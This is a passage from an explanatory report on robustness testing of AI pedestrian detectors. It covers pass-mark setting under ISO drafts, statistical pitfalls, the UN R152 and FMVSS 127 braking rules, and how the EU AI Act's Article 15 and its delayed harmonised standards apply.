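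ISO's draft of Part 3 suggests using formal methods for local changes in conditions and statistical methods to explore conditions more widely. The makers of the delivery vehicle could also divide the work by component. The braking controller receives a few numbers with a clear meaning, such as speed and estimated distance, so they could prove that it stops the vehicle in time whenever the distance estimate is accurate to within 1 metre. They would then have to test how often the camera is that accurate in rain.

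## Setting the pass mark and keeping the decision valid

ISO's draft of Part 3 contains a simple rule for deciding whether a test result is good enough for the vehicle to go on the road. The organisation sets a limit before the assessment, and the system passes if its measured performance drop, failure rate or probability of failure is lower than that limit. A result equal to the limit fails. The draft gives no numbers, but it requires the organisation to base the limit on the task, the input range, the particular use and its context, existing knowledge and good practice.

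Certification confirms that a product meets precisely defined requirements, as Winter, Eder and colleagues explain in *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a proposal from the testing company TÜV Austria and the Johannes Kepler University Linz. They add that the auditors' experience and judgement play a crucial role. Under the draft's rule, an auditor needs that judgement mainly to decide whether the reasons for the limit are convincing, since comparing two numbers requires little of it.

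The draft expects the organisation to set the limit at the start of the project. If it doesn't, it must do so during design and development, after evaluating a "baseline performance". This later option leaves room for abuse, because a team could measure its own unfinished detector, find a drop of 5.2 points, and set the limit at 5.5, all before the formal assessment. An assessor should ask which system provided the baseline, and whether the team had already seen the pictures in the final test.

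### Four ways to choose a limit

The most direct way is to start with the harm that people are willing to tolerate and work back to the component. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 delivery vehicles each drive 2,000 hours a year and the town accepts at most one collision with a pedestrian in ten years, which is 2 million hours of driving. If someone steps into a vehicle's path once every 20 hours, there will be 100,000 such encounters. If people also manage to jump aside in nine out of ten cases where the vehicle fails to stop, the permitted failure rate f follows from

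100,000 × f × 0.1 ≤ 1, so f ≤ 1 in 10,000.

The makers would need almost 30,000 approaches without a failure to support that claim with 95 percent confidence.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If people step out every five hours, the limit becomes 1 in 40,000. An average can also hide a high risk in rare conditions. If 10 percent of encounters happen in rain and the vehicle fails in 0.5 of every 10,000 dry encounters, it could fail in 5.5 of every 10,000 rainy ones and still meet the overall limit. The limit is also a rate of failures per encounter, whereas the detector's drop is a fall in the share of pedestrians it finds in pictures. To justify a limit on that drop in percentage points, the makers need recordings or simulations that link pedestrians missed in pictures to failures to stop.

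A limit based on human performance is easier to explain to the public. The makers could show people the same dry and rainy pictures and require that the detector's performance drop no more in rain than people's does. But such experiments measure attentive viewers rather than drivers, and a drop that is normal for people may still be too large for a vehicle that nobody supervises.

Makers replacing an earlier detector can require the new one to be at least as good. Both can process the same pictures, which makes the comparison easy and precise. But comparing only how much each detector's score drops in harder conditions can give the wrong result. If the old detector finds 90 percent of pedestrians in dry weather and 87 percent in rain, its score drops by 3 points. If the new one finds 97 percent and 93.5 percent, its score drops by 3.5 points. A rule against larger drops would reject the new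 detector, although it finds more pedestrians in both conditions.

A limit can also come from the state of the art, meaning what the best available detectors achieve in the same test. At least one product can meet such a limit, and it can be tightened as the technology improves. But if every detector on the market loses eight points in heavy rain, that loss is the state of the art and may still be dangerous.

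The makers should use tolerable risk to decide whether the vehicle may operate at all, because it is the only one of these starting points that depends on how many people get hurt. The other comparisons are useful checks. For example, if the best detectors do much better than the risk calculation requires, the makers should explain why their own detector doesn't.

### A drop of 3.0 points against a limit of 4

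Suppose the makers limit the loss in rain to 4 percentage points. Their improved detector found 1,940 of 2,000 pedestrians in dry weather and 1,880 of 2,000 in rain, a drop of 3.0 points, so it passes under the draft's rule. It would have failed the 3-point limit in the report's first illustration, because the drop must be lower than the limit, so an assessor should also ask why the limit rose.

The 95 percent interval for the drop runs from about 1.7 to 4.3 points, so the true drop could be above the limit. The draft doesn't mention this problem.

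Accepting the result follows the draft, but a detector whose true drop is exactly 4 points would pass about half the time. A stricter rule, requiring the whole interval to be below 4, would protect pedestrians better but fail many good detectors when the test is small. With 2,000 pedestrians in each set, a detector with a true drop of 3.0 points would pass only about one time in three. The makers should choose between the two rules before the test, when they don't yet know which one will favor them.

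The makers can test more pedestrians. With about 3,300 in each set, the interval would end below 4 points if the measured drop stayed at 3.0, but the measured drop will probably move a little. A detector with a true drop of 3.0 points needs about 6,700 in each set to have an 80 percent chance of passing the stricter rule. The makers should fix the number before testing starts, because a team that checks after every batch and stops at the first good result will pass too many bad detectors.

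They should also check how they collected their existing pictures. If the rainy pictures are copies of the dry ones with rain added by computer, and the detector missed 70 people it had found in the dry versions but found 10 it had missed, the correct interval is 2.1 to 3.9 points. The same totals then pass the stricter rule without further tests.

**Retrain the detector.** AESIA recommends repeating the cycle of tests and corrections until the system reaches its robustness goal. That makes sense during development, but it weakens the final decision. A detector with a true drop of 5 points has about an 8 percent chance of a measured drop below 4. If the team produces ten versions that are no better and gives each a fresh test, the chance that at least one passes is

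1 − 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 0.57.

An assessor should therefore ask how many versions the team tested. Retraining can also reduce the drop by making the detector worse. A version that finds 95 percent of pedestrians in dry weather and 93 percent in rain has a drop of 2 points, but it misses 20 more people in the rainy set than the current version. A minimum detection rate in rain would prevent such a version from passing.

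**Narrow the input range.** Before choosing this option, the makers need separate results for each band of rainfall. These figures are illustrative:

| Rain, mm per hour | Pedestrians | Missed | Found | Drop from 97.0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2.5 | 500 | 17 | 96.6% | 0.4 points |
| 2.5–5 | 500 | 20 | 96.0% | 1.0 points |
| 5–7.5 | 500 | 28 | 94.4% | 2.6 points |
| 7.5–10 | 500 | 55 | 89.0% | 8.0 points |

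The average drop is still 3.0 points, but almost half of the missed people were in the heaviest rain. The interval for that band runs from 5.2 to 10.8 points, so the drop there clearly exceeds a limit of 4. The draft requires makers to compare the drop with the limit in each part of the range. If they treat each band as a part with the same limit, the detector fails, and more tests would only confirm that.

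If the makers lower the rain limit from 10 to 7.5 mm per hour, the average drop shrinks to 1.3 points, with an interval from 0.1 to 2.6. The detector then passes comfortably because the test omits the heaviest rain band. It will still miss 11 percent of pedestrians if somebody sends the vehicle out in a downpour, so the vehicle has to measure the rain and stay off the road above the new limit. The report should also give the result for the omitted band, so a buyer can see why the limit exists.

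As a fallback, the vehicle could keep driving in the heaviest rain but slow to 15 km/h. It could then stop within about 5 metres, so the camera would have more than eight seconds to find a person 40 metres away, compared with almost three at full speed. But the extra time may not help, because someone in a dark coat may stay just as hard to see. The makers would have to test whole approaches at the lower speed and check that the vehicle reliably notices when the rain has become too heavy.

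With these figures, the makers should reject the detector for rain up to 10 mm per hour. They could accept it up to 7.5 mm per hour after collecting more pictures in the third band, where the drop of 2.6 points has an interval from 0.5 to 4.7. The fallback could later extend the range again if it passes its own tests.

### Standards that leave the number open

The road-vehicle standards also let makers choose their own limits. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers dangers that arise even though nothing has broken, such as when a camera misses a person in glare. Under it, makers set acceptance criteria for the remaining risk, then set targets for the tests that show whether those criteria are met. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends this approach to AI components. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish faster than a full standard because it needs less agreement.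 Neither document states what share of pedestrians a detector may miss.

Shortly before ISO/PAS 8800 appeared, Ullrich and colleagues judged that safety standards for AI in cars lagged behind general AI standards. They said the car standards paid too little attention to AI's dependence on data and to the whole life of a system.

For large aeroplanes, aviation regulators expect failures that would destroy the aircraft to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. This figure applies to whole aircraft systems, and EASA's AI guidance doesn't convert it into a permitted error rate for a neural network. Applicants define their own metrics, target values and thresholds, and how often they check that their design assumptions still hold. In 2019, the engineering society SAE International and EUROCAE began joint work on a standard for developing and certifying AI in aviation (SAE's ARP6983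 and EUROCAE's ED-324). It concerns the development process, so it also leaves the limit for a particular network to the applicant. A network that errs on several percent of its inputs can't meet the one-in-a-billion figure by itself, so engineers have to surround it with components that catch its errors.

It makes sense not to fix the limit in the standard, because a limit suitable for a delivery vehicle at 30 km/h would be too loose for a car on a motorway and needlessly strict for a camera that counts shoppers. But two suppliers can then conform to the same standard with limits of 2 and 10 points, and a buyer who compares only their certificates will see no difference.

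### Two braking rules that state a number

Governments have set numerical pass marks for one closely related product, automatic emergency braking in cars. The tests cover the whole vehicle, so the rules don't need to specify how well its camera must work.

UN Regulation No. 152 covers passenger cars and light vans, and the Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Australian Design Rule 98/02*, a consultation draft, reproduces its text. In the pedestrian test, a dummy of a child crosses the road at 5 km/h while the car approaches on a collision course. The regulation limits the speed at which a passenger car may hit the dummy:

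| Speed of the car | Highest impact speed, lightly loaded | Highest impact speed, fully loaded |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 40 km/h | 0 km/h | 0 km/h |
| 42 km/h | 0 km/h | 10 km/h |
| 45 km/h | 15 km/h | 15 km/h |
| 50 km/h | 25 km/h | 25 km/h |
| 60 km/h | 35 km/h | 35 km/h |

The limit is therefore closely related to the harm the rule is meant to reduce. A car that slows from 60 to 35 km/h still hits the child, but with about a third of its original kinetic energy.

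The test conditions are mild. The road must be dry, the temperature between 0 and 45°C, and the natural light above 2,000 lux, which excludes night. Testers also avoid driving towards or away from a low sun. The performance requirement applies only when the pedestrian is alone and unobstructed, and when no heavy rain, dense fog, snow or dirt affects the sensors. A pass would therefore be little evidence of how the delivery vehicle's camera performs in rain, or in light between 1,000 and 2,000 lux, the lowest part of its range.

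Outside these conditions, the braking system must not switch itself off or unreasonably change its behaviour, whereas the advice for the delivery vehicle is to stop when it leaves its range. The difference makes sense because a car has a driver, for whom imperfect help at night is better than none, while a driverless vehicle has nobody to take over from the camera.

A paragraph headed "Robustness of the system" requires testers to perform each scenario twice. If one run fails, they may repeat the failed run once, and the car needs two successful runs to pass the scenario. There is also a limit on the share of all runs that may fail, which is 10 percent for tests with a pedestrian, 10 percent for tests with another car and 20 percent for tests with a bicycle. These rules test whether the car performs consistently when conditions stay the same, whereas ISO/IEC's definition of robustness concerns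 changed conditions.

The 10 percent limit sounds like a statement about reliability, but the test is too short to support one. A passenger car faces three speeds and two loads, which makes six scenarios and 12 runs. One failure leads to a thirteenth run and a failure rate of 7.7 percent, which is acceptable. Two failures lead to 14 runs and a rate of 14.3 percent, so the car fails. If every run had the same independent probability p of failure, the probability of passing would be

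(1 − p)¹² × (1 + 12p).

A car that fails one run in ten would still pass 62 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent for a car that fails one in 100. Even 12 successful runs out of 12 rule out only failure rates above about 22 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The regulation partly makes up for this with other evidence. The manufacturer must document that the system works reliably and analyse the cause of every failed run, and the testers can add other speeds if they consider it justified.

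At the manufacturer's request, simulations can replace some of the tests, but at least 30 percent must take place on a real track. The regulation describes this minimum as a first step, with a reduction expected later.

The American rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, is stricter. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued it in May 2024. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, summarise its main requirements:

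| | UN Regulation No. 152 | FMVSS No. 127 |
|---|---|---|
| Light in pedestrian tests | Above 2,000 lux | Daylight and darkness |
| Highest speed at which the car must brake for pedestrians | 60 km/h | 72 km/h (45 mph) |
| Highest speed at which it must avoid another car completely | 40 or 42 km/h, depending on load | 100 km/h (62 mph) |

Harris and colleagues report NHTSA's estimate that the rule would prevent at least 360 deaths and over 24,000 injuries each year. Carmakers petitioned the agency to reconsider parts of the rule, including the ban on any contact in the tests and the use of multiple trials. NHTSA's reply, the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), clarified the warning signals, corrected an error in one pedestrian scenario, removed superfluous wording and denied the other requests. The industry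 then sued, and the case has been on hold since February 2025.

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for large carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031 (*Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). Preliminary tests of model year 2025 cars had shown that current systems struggle to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light. The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, said that the technology had "not progressed as much as expected".

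The two rules show the choice between tolerable risk and the state of the art. Cars can pass the UN test with current technology, but the test doesn't cover braking in the dark. In September 2025, Germany proposed further work on braking for pedestrians at night, and several delegations reacted positively, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for improvements to the AEBS Regulations* (2025). The American rule does cover darkness, but carmakers can't yet meet its limit, which won't protect anyone until it takes effect.

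A strict limit on missed pedestrians can make a system brake when nobody is there. NHTSA is now asking for data on this false braking. The UN regulation requires manufacturers to minimise it and show how the system behaves in a list of scenarios, but sets no percentage limit. The makers of the delivery vehicle should set limits for both kinds of error.

### Changes to chips, software and cameras

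A pass applies to the system that the makers tested. As with the toy detector, a chip that rounds numbers more coarsely can change the answers. Software that does the same calculations in a different order can change them too. For example, if a chip keeps two significant digits, 10 + 0.4 gives 10, and adding another 0.4 still gives 10. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 10 + 0.8 gives 11.

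ISO's draft recommends ("should") statistical tests to check that such changes don't push the system past its limits. It requires ("shall") any such assessment to consider, where applicable, the changed arithmetic of each operation and the effect of reordering. AESIA goes further and wants the test and production environments to be identical, or tools to be available that can make them identical.

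The makers can easily repeat the test by running the same 4,000 pictures on the vehicle's chip. Suppose the new chip finds the same number of people in dry weather, but in rain it misses 12 people who were found before and finds 4 who were missed. The detection rate in rain falls from 94.0 to 93.6 percent, and the drop from dry weather to rain grows from 3.0 to 3.4 points. That is still below the limit of 4, but it uses up 40 percent of the remaining margin. The makers should also check whether the 12 newly missed people are all children.

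A changed network needs a full new test. Ullrich and colleagues point out that fine-tuning, further training an existing network for a particular task, changes its parameters and makes earlier proofs and validation obsolete. A new camera or lens also needs new recordings, because the old pictures don't show what the new equipment would have captured.

Under UN Regulation No. 152, a vehicle manufacturer must report every modification of the vehicle type to the approval authority, which then either extends the approval or asks for further tests. A maker of AI software could use the same procedure internally, with a written list of changes that always require a test.

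### Recognising inputs outside the range

The decision also becomes invalid whenever the vehicle leaves its input range. The vehicle can detect this by measuring attributes such as rain and light with separate sensors, or a program can check each picture for signs that it is unusual. Separate sensors are easier to trust, but they cover only the attributes that the makers thought of, so they can miss other unusual conditions, such as a carnival.

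Programs that estimate how typical a picture is can be wrong. In 2019 Nalisnick and colleagues trained several types of network to do this, and networks that had learned from photographs of animals and vehicles rated pictures of house numbers as more typical than pictures of animals and vehicles. Christensen and colleagues left learned detectors out of their method because such a detector needs its own training and safety case, including a description of the range in which it works.

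Their aircraft example gives some evidence about the trade-off between safety and availability. Hardly any of the situations the method accepted were outside the range, but it also rejected about half of the valid ones. An aircraft function that switched itself off at every rejection would therefore have been unavailable in about half the situations it could handle. The example's inputs were a few numbers with clear meanings, which are much easier to judge than pictures.

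False alarms are a serious problem because unusual conditions are rare. Suppose it snows during 0.5 percent of the vehicle's working minutes, and a program detects 95 percent of the snowy minutes but also raises a false alarm in 1 percent of the others. In 100,000 minutes, it would raise 475 correct alarms and 995 false ones, so about two out of three would be false. The operator might then make the program less sensitive, which would let the vehicle drive through more snow. The makers should therefore set two limits before the test, one for missed snow and one for false alarms.

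Even a perfect program of this kind would not reduce the detector's ordinary errors. A child in dark clothes on a gloomy afternoon is within the delivery vehicle's range, so the program should not sound an alarm, but the detector may still miss the child.

### Field data and re-evaluation

Conditions can also change gradually. Trees grow in front of street lamps, the town opens a new school, and the lens gets scratched. ISO's draft therefore requires the organisation to collect data from actual use at regular intervals, chosen according to the risk, and compare the results with the original limits. If the limits were lowered whenever the detector's performance fell, the detector would never fail the test.

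This data is hard to collect because the vehicle's log doesn't include the people the detector missed. The makers need another source of correct answers, such as human labels on a random sample of recordings.

Small samples also produce many false alarms. Suppose the makers check 500 pedestrians in dry weather and 500 in rain, and react whenever the measured drop exceeds 4 points:

| Sample in each condition | Chance of an alarm if the true drop is still 3 points | Chance of an alarm if it has risen to 5 points |
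|---|---|---|
| 500 (one month) | 22% | 76% |
| 1,500 (three months) | 9% | 89% |

With monthly checks, the makers would investigate a healthy detector two or three times a year. Quarterly checks would produce fewer false alarms, but the makers might not notice a real decline for three months. They could do both, looking at the pictures after a bad month and restricting the vehicle after a bad quarter.

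The draft has no rule for what must happen when a later test exceeds the limit, so the makers should write one in advance. AESIA recommends that the system alert a human operator to both temporary lapses and lasting decline in performance. It also recommends that the provider restore the documented performance or, if that is impossible, correct the documents and inform the organisations that use the system.

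Some systems also have a planned re-evaluation, for example halfway through their life. The draft requires the organisation to repeat the original tests and those from operation, and to document how the network and its input range have changed. It also recommends using data that represent the current conditions of use. Comparing results on the old and new data helps to find the cause of a problem. If the detector does as well as ever on the old pictures but worse on the new ones, the streets have probably changed. If it does worse on the old pictures too, something has changed in the network, the software or the chip. This comparison works only if the developers haven't since used the old test pictures for training.

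### Systems that keep learning

Some networks continue to adjust their parameters during use, so the network in use a week later may differ from the one tested. ISO's draft requires the organisation to assess each updated network on both the new data and the earlier data, and to keep the results.

Testing on the earlier data matters because a network can lose old abilities as it gains new ones. For example, if a vehicle's detector keeps learning from street scenes all winter, its detection rate might rise from 92 to 96 percent in dark, wet scenes but fall from 97 to 93 percent in bright summer scenes. A test on recent pictures would show only the improvement, and the decline would not become visible until the vehicle met crowds in June.

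The makers could avoid much of this difficulty by letting the vehicles collect pictures continuously but releasing a new network only a few times a year. Each release would be a fixed version that has to pass the test before vehicles use it on the street. The makers would need new test pictures for every release, since a team that tries many versions on the same pictures will eventually find one that passes by luck.

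The draft recommends one last assessment when the makers retire the detector. The results can serve as the baseline for the next detector's limit, as long as the makers have also kept the input range, the labelling rules and the test pictures.

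## How European law relies on these measurements

In the European Union, a supplier's choice of tests and pass marks can have legal consequences. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires "high-risk" systems to be robust. These include programs that rank job applicants or mark exams, and AI safety components in products such as medical devices. The Act states this requirement in general terms and leaves the technical detail to European standards, but the standard on robustness is not finished.

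### What Article 15 requires

*Article 15* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. It gives no number for that level. According to *Recital 74*, an explanatory passage in the Act, the appropriate level depends on the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. Article 15 also requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but sets no deadline.

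Suppose a town installs the delivery vehicle's pedestrian detector at a crossing, where it keeps the traffic lights red while someone is in the road. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components for managing road traffic, so Article 15 would probably apply. The supplier would have to state the detector's accuracy and the metric used in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions would also have to include the level of robustness that the supplier has tested and any known circumstances that could affect it. But neither article specifies which changes to test, so a buyer still couldn't compare two suppliers' robustness figures.

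Article 15 also requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. That sounds stricter than "appropriate", because a supplier can nearly always add another safeguard, and the article doesn't explain how to reconcile the two. It allows backups, such as a radar that keeps the lights red when the camera fails. If a system keeps learning, its developers must reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, if a detector that learns from its own labels missed a child in a picture, it would treat that picture as an example of an empty road.

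Article 15 classes deliberate attacks under cybersecurity, although ISO/IEC and DIN treat them as part of robustness. A supplier therefore can't assume a European robustness standard will cover them. A separate draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), covers cybersecurity and went out for comment in May 2026.

Nolte and colleagues' *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal analysis, identifies four general problems with Article 15. The article leaves important terms undefined, and the role of accuracy is unclear, as are the meanings of "lifecycle" and "consistently". The Act also regulates whole systems, whereas machine-learning researchers mostly test models. At the crossing, the camera's network might miss 9 percent of pedestrians in rain while the camera and radar together miss only 1 percent. The law concerns the 1 percent figure,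 because it describes the whole system. "Consistently" is also hard to apply. A detector that finds 94 percent of pedestrians every month is steadier than one that alternates between 99 and 91 percent, but has a lower average.

### Which products the duty covers

A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as marking exams, or because it is a safety component of a product that needs an outside safety assessment. The Act divides the laws on such products into Sections A and B. Article 15 applies directly to products in Section A. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to products in Section B, and Article 15 isn't one of them. The laws on those products are to adopt corresponding requirements "in due course", according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act and set new dates.

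| System | Source of the robustness duty | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring or exam marking | Article 15 | 2 December 2027 |
| Section A products, such as medical devices | Article 15 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | New requirements under the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |
| Motor vehicles | Future rules under vehicle-approval law | None in the AI Act |

Motor vehicles are in Section B. EU approval law generally counts a four-wheeled road vehicle as a motor vehicle if its top speed exceeds 25 km/h, so the delivery vehicle, at 30 km/h, would probably be one. A version limited to 20 km/h might count as machinery. This difference mattered until July 2026, because machinery was in Section A. The amendment moved machinery to Section B, so Article 15 now applies directly to neither version.

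The slower version may still face a binding robustness requirement first. The Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect those of the AI Act, and those requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. For motor vehicles, the Commission only has to take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes new detailed rules.

If a supplier has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. This exemption gives suppliers a reason to launch early and to avoid improving old designs. The crossing detector could benefit only until 2 August 2030, when systems intended for public authorities must comply.

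### How a standard becomes legal evidence

A harmonised standard begins when the European Commission requests one from the European standards organisations. Their experts draft the text, and the Commission checks whether it matches the law. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, authorities must presume that a system that complies with the standard also meets the matching legal requirement. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this shifts the burden of proof to the authorities.

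If the supplier of the crossing detector showed that it had followed such a standard, an authority would have to prove that the detector still did not meet the legal requirements. Without a standard to follow, the supplier would have to convince the authority that its rain test and its limit of 4 points were appropriate.

The presumption applies only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements", according to *Article 40* of the Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. If a standard covered noise and weather but not learning from a system's own outputs, the supplier would have to justify its approach to such learning separately. An annex to each cited standard will show which clause matches which legal requirement. If a standard told suppliers how to choose a limit but set none, as the ISO/IEC drafts do, a supplier could gain the presumption with a limit it chose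 itself.

Harmonised standards are voluntary, but a supplier of certain biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, can assess its own product only if it has applied harmonised standards that cover the requirements. Otherwise it needs an outside assessor.

None of the ISO/IEC robustness documents gives this presumption. The European edition of ISO/IEC 24029-1 is a technical report without requirements, although *Lost in Vagueness* describes it as a harmonised standard. European adoption alone does not give a document this legal effect.

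### Missed deadlines

The Commission requested standards in 2023, before the AI Act had passed, and replaced the request in 2025 with one that matched the final law. Robustness is one of ten areas on the Commission's list. CEN and CENELEC missed the first deadline, 30 April 2025, and another in August 2025. In a newsletter on AI standards, Adam Leon Smith attributes the delay to complex work, limited resources and the need for a large and diverse committee to agree.

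CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the exceptional steps the two organisations took in October 2025. They asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, and aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. They also decided to skip the final vote on a standard if the result of its public enquiry was positive. The committee would then deal with readers' comments in the next edition, so the first edition could contain faults that readers had already pointed out.

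The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Regulation 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them to the dates in the table. The EU attributed the postponement to late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. The new dates are fixed, so the duties will apply even if the standards are late again.

Article 41 of the AI Act lets the European Commission write "common specifications" if the standards organisations miss a deadline or deliver an inadequate text, and if it expects no suitable standard within a reasonable period. Following these specifications gives a supplier the same presumption of conformity as following a harmonised standard. They are harder to ignore than a harmonised standard, because a supplier who departs from them must show that its own solution is at least equivalent.

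### The missing robustness part

JTC 21, the European AI committee, originally planned one standard for both accuracy and robustness, as Part 2 of its AI trustworthiness framework, prEN 18229. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), a catalogue entry from the Serbian standards institute (ISS), lists 6 January 2026 as the closing date for comments on a draft. According to the summary, the draft was to set general requirements and a method for adapting them to particular fields and applications.

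The committee has since divided the work. DIN lists Part 4 on accuracy and Part 5 on robustness as separate projects, both started on 4 August 2026. Part 2 seems to have become a standard on transparency. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists a new draft, dated January 2027, with the old title but a summary about transparency.

DIN lists neither a draft nor a summary of Part 5, so an assessor can't yet prepare for its requirements. The closest available information is the summary of Part 4 in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, which describes requirements and guidance "not specific to any particular sector". The summary no longer mentions a method for adapting them to particular fields.

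Part 5 will almost certainly miss its target of late 2026. A draft could come soon, because the committee can reuse text from the old Part 2. But Part 5 must then go through public enquiry, publication, the Commission's review and citation before 2 December 2027 for suppliers to have the presumption of conformity when the first duties begin.

### Should one standard cover every sector?

Tamponi and colleagues argue in *Lost in Vagueness* that general standards leave two essential matters undefined: which aspect of performance should stay stable ("robustness of what") and which changes the system must withstand ("robustness to what").

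Their example for the first is a filter that selects safe videos for children. It should block some harmless videos rather than show a harmful one. A shop's theft detector may need the opposite balance, with some false alarms in exchange for catching most thieves. A single accuracy figure hides this difference. Suppose the filter makes 50 errors on 1,000 clear videos, and 5 of those errors are harmful videos that it lets through. On 1,000 blurred videos it also makes 50 errors, but 30 of them are harmful videos that it lets through. Accuracy is 95 percent both times, so the performance drop is zero, although children see six times as many harmful videos.

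The relevant changes depend on the use, the data and the model. A program that reads medical scans may have to cope with a different scanner, radiation dose or patient size, while a text system has to cope with typing errors. Deliberate attacks matter for a self-driving car but may not matter for a researcher forecasting the spread of a virus.

Tamponi and colleagues propose several layers of standards. General standards would define shared principles and terms. Standards for each field would identify its risks and guide the choice of tests. A regularly updated collection would hold test methods, benchmarks and lessons from supervised trials, and suppliers could propose additions. For the crossing detector, the general standards might require a stated input range and limit, the traffic standards might list rain, low sun and partly hidden children, and the collection might contain the best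 current rain test.

The proposal would give suppliers much clearer instructions. But someone would have to review the additions, since a supplier has a reason to propose tests that its own product passes. The extra standards would also need experts and time, and JTC 21 is already late with the general ones.

General standards have advantages. One text can cover hiring, exam marking and medical devices, including fields that lack the experienced standards committees that cars and aircraft have. A text that names no software also leaves room for better methods. If it prescribed one attack program, suppliers could train their networks to resist that program while leaving them vulnerable to stronger ones. General standards also avoid setting a single limit for every system, which would look precise but be unrelated to the harm each system can do.

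These are good reasons to leave numbers and tools out of a general standard, but not to leave out the two matters that Tamponi and colleagues identify. Part 5 could require every supplier to state and justify the performance it wants to preserve, the changes it has tested and the loss of performance it accepts. That would answer much of the criticism without a separate standard for every field.

The EU has also taken a step towards more specific standards. The 2026 amendment requires the Commission to request documents that help suppliers meet the AI Act and the law on their product together. These documents are supposed to build on harmonised standards that the Commission has already cited, so they may have to wait until it cites the general standards.

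### Who writes the standards and who can read them

The experts who draft the standards join JTC 21 through their national standards bodies. The European Commission told an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that the experts' work was private, market-driven and based on consensus. Seven Commission officials were registered as non-voting observers. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard that doesn't match the law, but it can't otherwise interfere with the technical content. So if several rain tests would satisfy the law, the committee decides which one goes into the standard. Suppliers may use another test, but they don't get the presumption of conformity for it.

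The inquiry followed a complaint in July 2025 from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying. The group argued that a few large companies dominate the work, and asked for the experts' affiliations and the minutes of their meetings to be made public. The European Commission (2025) had already told the group that the minutes and member lists couldn't be shared widely because of data protection and copyright. It suggested that interested people join through their national body.

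The Ombudsman decided on 25 November 2026 that there had been no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, and it reviews the substance of their standards. But she encouraged the Commission to push for more openness, and her office announced this request two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

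The complaint has a strong legal basis. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards are part of EU law, and in 2024 it found an overriding public interest in access to them. Those rulings help people who want to read a finished standard more than those who want to follow work in progress, which is confidential, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Confidentiality may help experts change their minds and compromise, but the committee could publish each expert's employer without revealing what anyone said.

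Cost is another barrier, even for public drafts. A car manufacturer can easily afford one document, but a researcher comparing a dozen could spend hundreds of euros. Tamponi and colleagues note that researchers often use other definitions of robustness because access to the standards is restricted. This makes the researchers' results harder to apply to the standards.

In October 2026 the Commission proposed changes to speed up standard-setting. Faster work would help suppliers who need a standard before the duties begin, but it can also leave less opportunity to correct a text, as the decision to skip final votes shows.

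### General-purpose models

Article 15 doesn't apply on its own to a general-purpose model, one that can perform many different tasks, such as the large language models behind chatbots. It does apply to a high-risk system built on such a model. If a company sells a hiring program that uses another firm's language model, the company must ensure that the whole program is robust, for instance to spelling errors in a CV. Because the company may not be able to examine the model itself, the Act requires the two firms to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the company needs.

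The model's developer has different duties. If the model is capable enough to pose what the Act calls "systemic risk", the developer must test it against deliberate attacks, reduce the risks and protect it from theft and intrusion. The Act sets no general robustness requirement like Article 15's for these models.

A harmonised standard could give developers of general-purpose models a presumption of conformity too, but by October 2026 the Commission had not requested one. Developers can instead demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary code of practice that the Commission has endorsed, but the code doesn't shift the burden of proof to the authorities as a harmonised standard would.

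## Tracking progress across systems and years

The makers of the delivery vehicle will replace its detector from time to time, and they want to know whether each new version is better than the last. To find out, they need to measure each version at least once, under the same conditions, so that only the detector differs.

### Three conditions for comparing networks

ISO/IEC's three conditions for a fair comparison (the same task, the same input range and the same objective) concern mathematical proofs, but comparisons of ordinary test results can also be unfair when any of these differ.

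Suppose the makers' chart shows a performance drop in rain of 3.0 percentage points last year and 1.3 points this year. If they also lowered the rain limit from 10 to 7.5 millimetres per hour, the detector may not have improved, because the old version also had a drop of 1.3 points up to 7.5 millimetres per hour. Changing the objective can also make the comparison misleading. The makers' rain test gave a drop of 3.0 points but a changed answer in 4.0 percent of cases, so reporting the first figure one year and the second the next would make the detector seem worse. If the new version must also tell cyclists from pedestrians, its task is harder, so its score isn't comparable with the old one.

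The three conditions don't deal with chance. A drop measured on two separate sets of 2,000 pedestrians has a standard error of about 0.65 points. If the makers collect new pictures every year, the difference between two such drops has a standard error of

0.65 × √2 ≈ 0.92 points,

so a change of less than about 1.8 points could be random. Running both detectors on the same pictures removes much of this variation, as long as nobody has trained a detector on them.

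### NIST's face recognition tests

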